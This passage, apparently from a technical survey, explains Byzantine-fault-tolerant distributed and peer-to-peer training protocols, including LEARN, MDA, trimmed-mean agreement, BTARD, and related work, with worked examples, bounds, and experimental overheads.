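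El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that a protocol for either problem can be turned into one for the other, with essentially the same $C$. The easier direction is using a learning protocol to solve averaging. Each peer $j$ gets the loss $\frac12\|\theta-x^{(j)}\|^2$, where $x^{(j)}$ is its starting vector. The gradient of this loss is $\theta-x^{(j)}$, so the gradient of the average loss is $\theta-\bar x$, and peers that train on these losses approach the average of their starting vectors. In the example with 0, 1 and 5, training would lead them towards 2.

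For the other direction, they give an algorithm called LEARN. All peers start with the same model, and step $t$ works as follows:

1. Each peer computes a gradient on its own data.
2. The peers run averaging agreement on the gradients, with $N=\lceil\log_2 t\rceil$. Their results are then at most $1/t$ times as far apart as the gradients were.
3. Each peer updates its model with its own result.
4. The peers run averaging agreement on the models, with $N=1$, which at least halves the distance between them.

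At the end, the peers use a shared random seed to pick a step, and each returns its model from that step.

The agreement on gradients limits how far the models can separate, and the agreement on models brings them back together. If $s_t$ is the largest distance between honest models and $D_t$ the largest distance between honest gradients, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[s_{t+1}^2\big] \;\leq\; \tfrac12\,s_t^2 + \frac{\eta^2}{2t^2}\,D_t^2.$$

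The last term shrinks as $t$ grows, so the models converge to one another even with a constant learning rate $\eta$, unlike in ByzSGD. The factor of one-half comes from the agreement protocol.

LEARN can take a long time when the final models must be close together. If $\delta$ is the maximum distance allowed between them, the number of steps grows in proportion to $1/\delta^3$ and the batch size in proportion to $1/\delta^2$. Halving $\delta$ therefore takes eight times as many steps, with batches up to four times as large.

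If the data are i.i.d., $K$ is zero and the peers can skip the agreement on gradients. Each peer takes a step with its own gradient, and then the peers agree on the models. El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that this version can make the gradient's norm as small as desired. ByzSGD's proof could not guarantee this because of noise, which the growing batches remove here.

### Two protocols for averaging agreement

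One solution is to repeat MDA for several rounds, each starting with the results of the last. This requires $n\geq 6f+1$, because with six peers, one of them Byzantine, a round can make almost no progress. Suppose the five honest peers hold −1, −1, 0, 1 and 1, and each waits for five values, including its own. The attacker delays one of the 1s on its way to the two peers at −1, and sends them −1.96 instead. They receive −1.96, −1, −1, 0 and 1. MDA averages the four closest values, −1.96 to 0, and returns −0.99. The attacker does the reverse to the two peers at 1, which move to 0.99. The gap between the lowest and highest honest values shrinks by only 1%, and would shrink even less if the attacker sent a value closer to −2. With seven peers, the gap shrinks by at least a fifth per round.

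The other solution needs only $n\geq 3f+1$ peers, the minimum for any protocol. It combines the trimmed mean with reliable broadcast, in which peers forward each other's messages so that a Byzantine peer cannot get different recipients to accept different vectors. A further exchange ensures that any two honest peers have at least $n-f$ vectors in common. Each peer then takes the trimmed mean, dropping $f$ values from each end.

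Neither solution needs ByzSGD's assumption that every delivery pattern has a positive probability. In the trimmed-mean protocol, reliable broadcast and the further exchange guarantee the overlap. For MDA, the overlap follows from counting. With 24 peers, three of them Byzantine, each honest peer averages at least 15 of the 21 honest vectors, so any two honest peers share at least nine. Both solutions therefore work even if the attacker chooses the order of delivery, as long as it cannot delay all messages forever.

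For 24 peers, each set to tolerate as many Byzantine ones as its protocol allows, the formulas give the following guarantees:

| | MDA | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|
| Byzantine peers tolerated | 3 | 7 |
| Rounds to halve the distance between models | 3 | 10 |
| Rounds to agree on gradients at step 1,000 | 21 | 31 |
| Guaranteed $C$ | 1.4 | 6.8 |

At step 1,000, LEARN with MDA could therefore need 24 rounds and more than 13,000 full-size messages. Each round of the trimmed-mean protocol also takes several exchanges because of the broadcast.

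### What unequal data make impossible

A guarantee with $C$ above 1 is weak when the peers' data differ. If a hospital ignores everyone else and trains until its own gradient is zero, the other honest gradients at its model are at most $K$ long, so the gradient of the average loss is shorter than $K$. In the worst case, a protocol with $C=1.4$ or $C=6.8$ may do worse than training alone. Setting the protocol to tolerate fewer Byzantine peers makes $C$ much smaller. With 24 peers, MDA's $C$ is about 0.47 for $f=2$ and 0.16 for $f=1$.

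A better protocol could improve these numbers, but only to a limited extent. Suppose peer A holds 0, B and C hold 1, and D is Byzantine and pretends to hold 0. The attacker delays C's messages to A and B, so A sees two 0s, including its own, and a 1 from B. A cannot rule out that B is the Byzantine peer and that all the honest peers started with 0. In that case the definition requires A to output exactly 0, so A must output 0 here too. The other honest peers must end up close to A, so they also approach 0, although the honest average is 2/3.

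No asynchronous protocol that waits for $n-f$ vectors can guarantee a $C$ below $2f/h$, where $h=n-f$ is the number of honest peers. Because the two problems are equivalent, no training algorithm can do so either. With 24 peers, the limit is 0.29 for $f=3$ and 0.82 for $f=7$. On a synchronous network, the limit is $f/h$.

### Measured slowdowns

El-Mhamdi and colleagues measured how many updates per second their algorithms performed with ten peers and $f=1$. In the baseline, each peer also sent its updates to all the others, but the updates were simply averaged. With i.i.d. data, MDA was at most 1.7 times slower than the baseline, and the version for unequal data was almost three times slower than that. The trimmed mean was somewhat more than ten times slower than the baseline, and allowing for unequal data doubled that slowdown. Small models slowed down the most, because the baseline left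 much of the network's capacity unused when training them.

In a separate run with seven peers, models trained with the algorithms improved about as much per pass through the data as the baseline did. These tests measured the overhead of protection and included no attack. They also understate the overhead of removing the servers, since all peers in the baseline already exchanged everything with each other.

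### Twenty-four machines with and without servers

With six servers and 18 workers, GuanYu and ByzSGD tolerate one Byzantine server and five Byzantine workers, or six machines in total. Two Byzantine servers exceed the limit even if all the workers are honest. If the 24 machines are instead peers, any seven can be Byzantine with the trimmed mean, and any three with MDA.

Suppose an attacker captures machines at random. The table shows the chance that the system stays within its limits:

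| Machines captured | Six servers and 18 workers | 24 peers, MDA | 24 peers, trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 86% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 75% | 0% | 100% |
| 6 | 38% | 0% | 100% |
| 7 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 8 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

An attacker who can choose its targets needs only two servers to defeat the divided system, four peers to defeat MDA and eight to defeat the trimmed mean. But the designer of a divided system can protect its few servers especially well. If six servers sit in guarded data centres and the other 18 machines are ordinary office computers, the divided system may be safer than peers that use MDA.

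El-Mhamdi and colleagues write that their method "can easily be adapted" to separate servers and workers, as in ByzSGD. The servers would then use averaging agreement to keep their models close to one another. If the trimmed-mean condition applied to them unchanged, four servers would be enough to tolerate one Byzantine server, whereas ByzSGD needs five. A peer that trusts its own gradient can avoid MDA's search through all subsets by discarding the $f$ gradients furthest from its own, but this requires $n\geq 7f+1$. A server could not use this shortcut because it has no gradient of its own to compare with.

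### Giving each peer a share of the vector

Peers can avoid sending whole vectors to everyone if each aggregates only one part. In butterfly all-reduce, each of 24 peers cuts its gradient into 24 parts. Peer 1 collects everyone's first part, combines them and sends the result to all, peer 2 does the same with the second part, and so on. Each peer sends the equivalent of about 1.9 full vectors, and the amount stays below two however many peers there are.

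This makes every peer the only server for its part of the update, so a single Byzantine peer can falsify that part. *Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues, 2021) protects the method with checks instead of replication. Its design, BTARD, assumes fewer than half of the peers are Byzantine and that all peers can read the same training data. Every peer also knows which mini-batch each peer should use, so any peer can repeat another's work.

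Aggregators use a rule called CenteredClip. For inputs $g_i$ and a chosen limit $\tau$, its result $x$ satisfies

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}(g_i-x)\,\min\Big\{1,\frac{\tau}{\|g_i-x\|}\Big\}=0.$$

An input further than $\tau$ from the result counts as if it were only $\tau$ away. For example, with inputs of 1, 2 and 6 and $\tau=2$, the result is 2.5. The differences from the result are −1.5, −0.5 and 3.5, which add up to zero after the last is cut to 2. If a dishonest aggregator reported 3 instead, the differences after the same cut would be −2, −1 and 2, which add up to −1.

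Peers can make this check on long vectors without collecting all the inputs. The aggregator first publishes a hash of its result. The peers then jointly draw a random direction, and each publishes one number, the component of its own clipped difference in that direction. If these numbers do not add up to zero, someone has cheated. The traffic per peer is $O(d+n^2)$, and for 24 peers the $n^2$ term is tiny compared with the millions of entries in a gradient.

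Byzantine peers could still send bad gradients or publish false numbers to cover for a dishonest aggregator. To catch this, the peers randomly choose a few validators after each step. Each validator repeats another peer's calculation instead of computing a new gradient. If it finds a discrepancy, it accuses that peer, and the other peers repeat the calculation. They ban the accused peer if the accusation is true and the validator if it is false.

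Recalculation cannot show whether a peer failed to send a message. A peer that does not receive one can have the sender removed, but must then leave too. Each such exchange removes at least one Byzantine peer and at most one honest peer, so the attackers cannot gain a majority this way. For example, if seven of 16 peers are Byzantine, at most six of the remaining 14 are.

Gorbunov and colleagues tested BTARD with 16 peers, seven of which attacked at every step until the others banned them. With strong clipping and one validator per step, an image classifier's training recovered from every attack except the one from *A Little Is Enough*. Recovering from that attack required two validators, which use an eighth of the computing power. The peers usually banned all seven attackers within 150 steps, which is plausible because with one validator and one target drawn at random, catching all seven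 should take about 37 steps on average.

BTARD also recovered when used to train ALBERT-large, a language model, with seven of the 16 machines malicious. That test left out the attacks from *A Little Is Enough* and *Fall of Empires*, which are hard to run efficiently across real machines.

The design does not suit hospitals with private data, because validators must be able to recompute any gradient. It also relies on deadlines to detect missing messages. When the data is public and volunteers provide the computers, the design avoids both exchanging whole vectors and relying on a trusted server.

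Some later volunteer training does not keep this independence. *Agora* averages its models with a modified butterfly all-reduce, but only machines run by the organiser, Pluralis, aggregate the parts. Volunteers send data for averaging and receive the results. This puts aggregation on machines with fast, reliable connections, but participants have to trust those machines.

When machines hold different parts of a model, as in *Agora*, robust aggregation cannot check the intermediate results they pass to each other. *SENTINEL* (2026) adds verifier nodes to check them.

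### Asking only a few peers

A peer can also reduce traffic by combining models from a small random sample of other peers. In *Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning* (El Mrini, Farhadkhani and Guerraoui, 2025), each peer updates its model with its momentum, requests models from $s$ random peers and combines them with its own using a robust rule. The total number of messages grows with $n\log n$ instead of $n^2$. Because peers request models instead of accepting whatever others send, an attacker can't reach everyone at every step.

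The danger is that some peer will eventually draw a sample with a Byzantine majority. In a simulation with 100,000 peers, 10% of them Byzantine, El Mrini and colleagues found that requesting 30 models was enough to prevent this for 200 steps. With these numbers, there is still about a 6% chance that at least one honest peer draws a Byzantine majority at some point.

They also trained an image classifier with 20 peers, three of which were Byzantine. Requesting six models per step gave about the same accuracy as requesting all 19, despite attacks that sent different models to different peers. The convergence proof does not cover the six-model run because it requires aggregation to reduce the spread of the honest models. With only four honest models guaranteed in each sample, the proof's bound allows the squared spread to grow by 22%, even with a perfect aggregation rule.

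*Giskard* (Touat, Sabater et al., 2026) arranges peers in a tree of small committees that compute on encrypted shares. The committees find an approximate median for each parameter by repeatedly counting how many values are at or below a proposed number. If all values lie between −8 and 8, four counts locate the median within an interval of length 1. A Byzantine peer can change each count by at most one. Random noise in the counts protects privacy.

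In experiments with up to a million participants, Giskard reduced the traffic of the busiest participant almost a thousandfold compared with its closest competitor. It requires a synchronous network and tolerates Byzantine participants as long as they make up less than a quarter of the total. The proof assumes that the attacker chooses which participants to control before the protocol starts. The committees stay the same afterwards, so an attacker who could take over participants later might need to capture only one small committee.

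### Better agreement on long vectors

Two papers from September 2026 improve the agreement step. *Faster Convergence of Multidimensional Approximate Agreement via Smallest Enclosing Balls* (Melnyk, 2026) gives a protocol that reduces the radius of the smallest ball around the honest vectors by about 29% per round. Its validity condition is that the final vectors lie in the convex hull of the honest starting vectors, meaning that each is a weighted average of them. The best earlier protocol with the same condition reduced the distance between vectors by only about 6% per round. For a model with $d$ parameters and $f$ Byzantine peers, this condition requires more than $(d+1)f$ peers, even on a synchronous network. A model with 1.75 million parameters would need more than 1.75 million peers to tolerate one Byzantine peer, so the protocol is useless for training it.

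*Fast Multidimensional Approximate Agreement with Optimal Resilience Using Ball Validity* (Milentijević and Schmid, 2026) avoids this by relaxing the requirement. It takes the smallest ball containing the honest starting vectors and only requires the final vectors to stay within a fixed multiple of the ball's radius from its centre. The protocol needs $n>3f$ on a synchronous network and $n>4f$ on an asynchronous one, where the multiple is about 6.3. With 24 asynchronous peers, it tolerates five Byzantine ones, more than MDA but fewer than the trimmed mean.

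The paper's asynchronous result implies averaging agreement with $C$ of at most about 5.2, whatever the number of peers. The trimmed mean guarantees $C=4f/\sqrt{h}$, which gets worse in larger networks. With 1,000 peers, 249 of them Byzantine, it is about 36. But in the worst case the new protocol shrinks the radius by only about 3% per round, so halving it can take 22 rounds. The paper's comparison lists MDA as needing $n>7f$, which is the condition for shrinking the distance by a fifth per round. MDA still converges with as few as $6f+1$ peers, but more slowly.

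*Approximate Agreement Algorithms for Byzantine Collaborative Learning* proves that replacing the rule that follows MDA's selection step with the geometric median can prevent convergence. It proposes a method that first restricts each parameter to a safe range. In tests with ten peers, one of them Byzantine, and unequal data, this method reached over 78% accuracy in every setting. But its guaranteed error grows with $\sqrt d$, so the guarantee is weak for large models.

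On a synchronous network, peers can also agree exactly on one set of vectors, as *Centroid Approximation for Byzantine-Tolerant Federated Learning* (2025) describes. This prevents drift, as state machine replication does. Exact agreement takes $f+1$ rounds, or four if three of 24 peers may be Byzantine. On the same network, MDA would need about nine rounds at step 1,000 to bring the gradients as close together as LEARN requires, so approximate agreement is not always faster when messages have a deadline.
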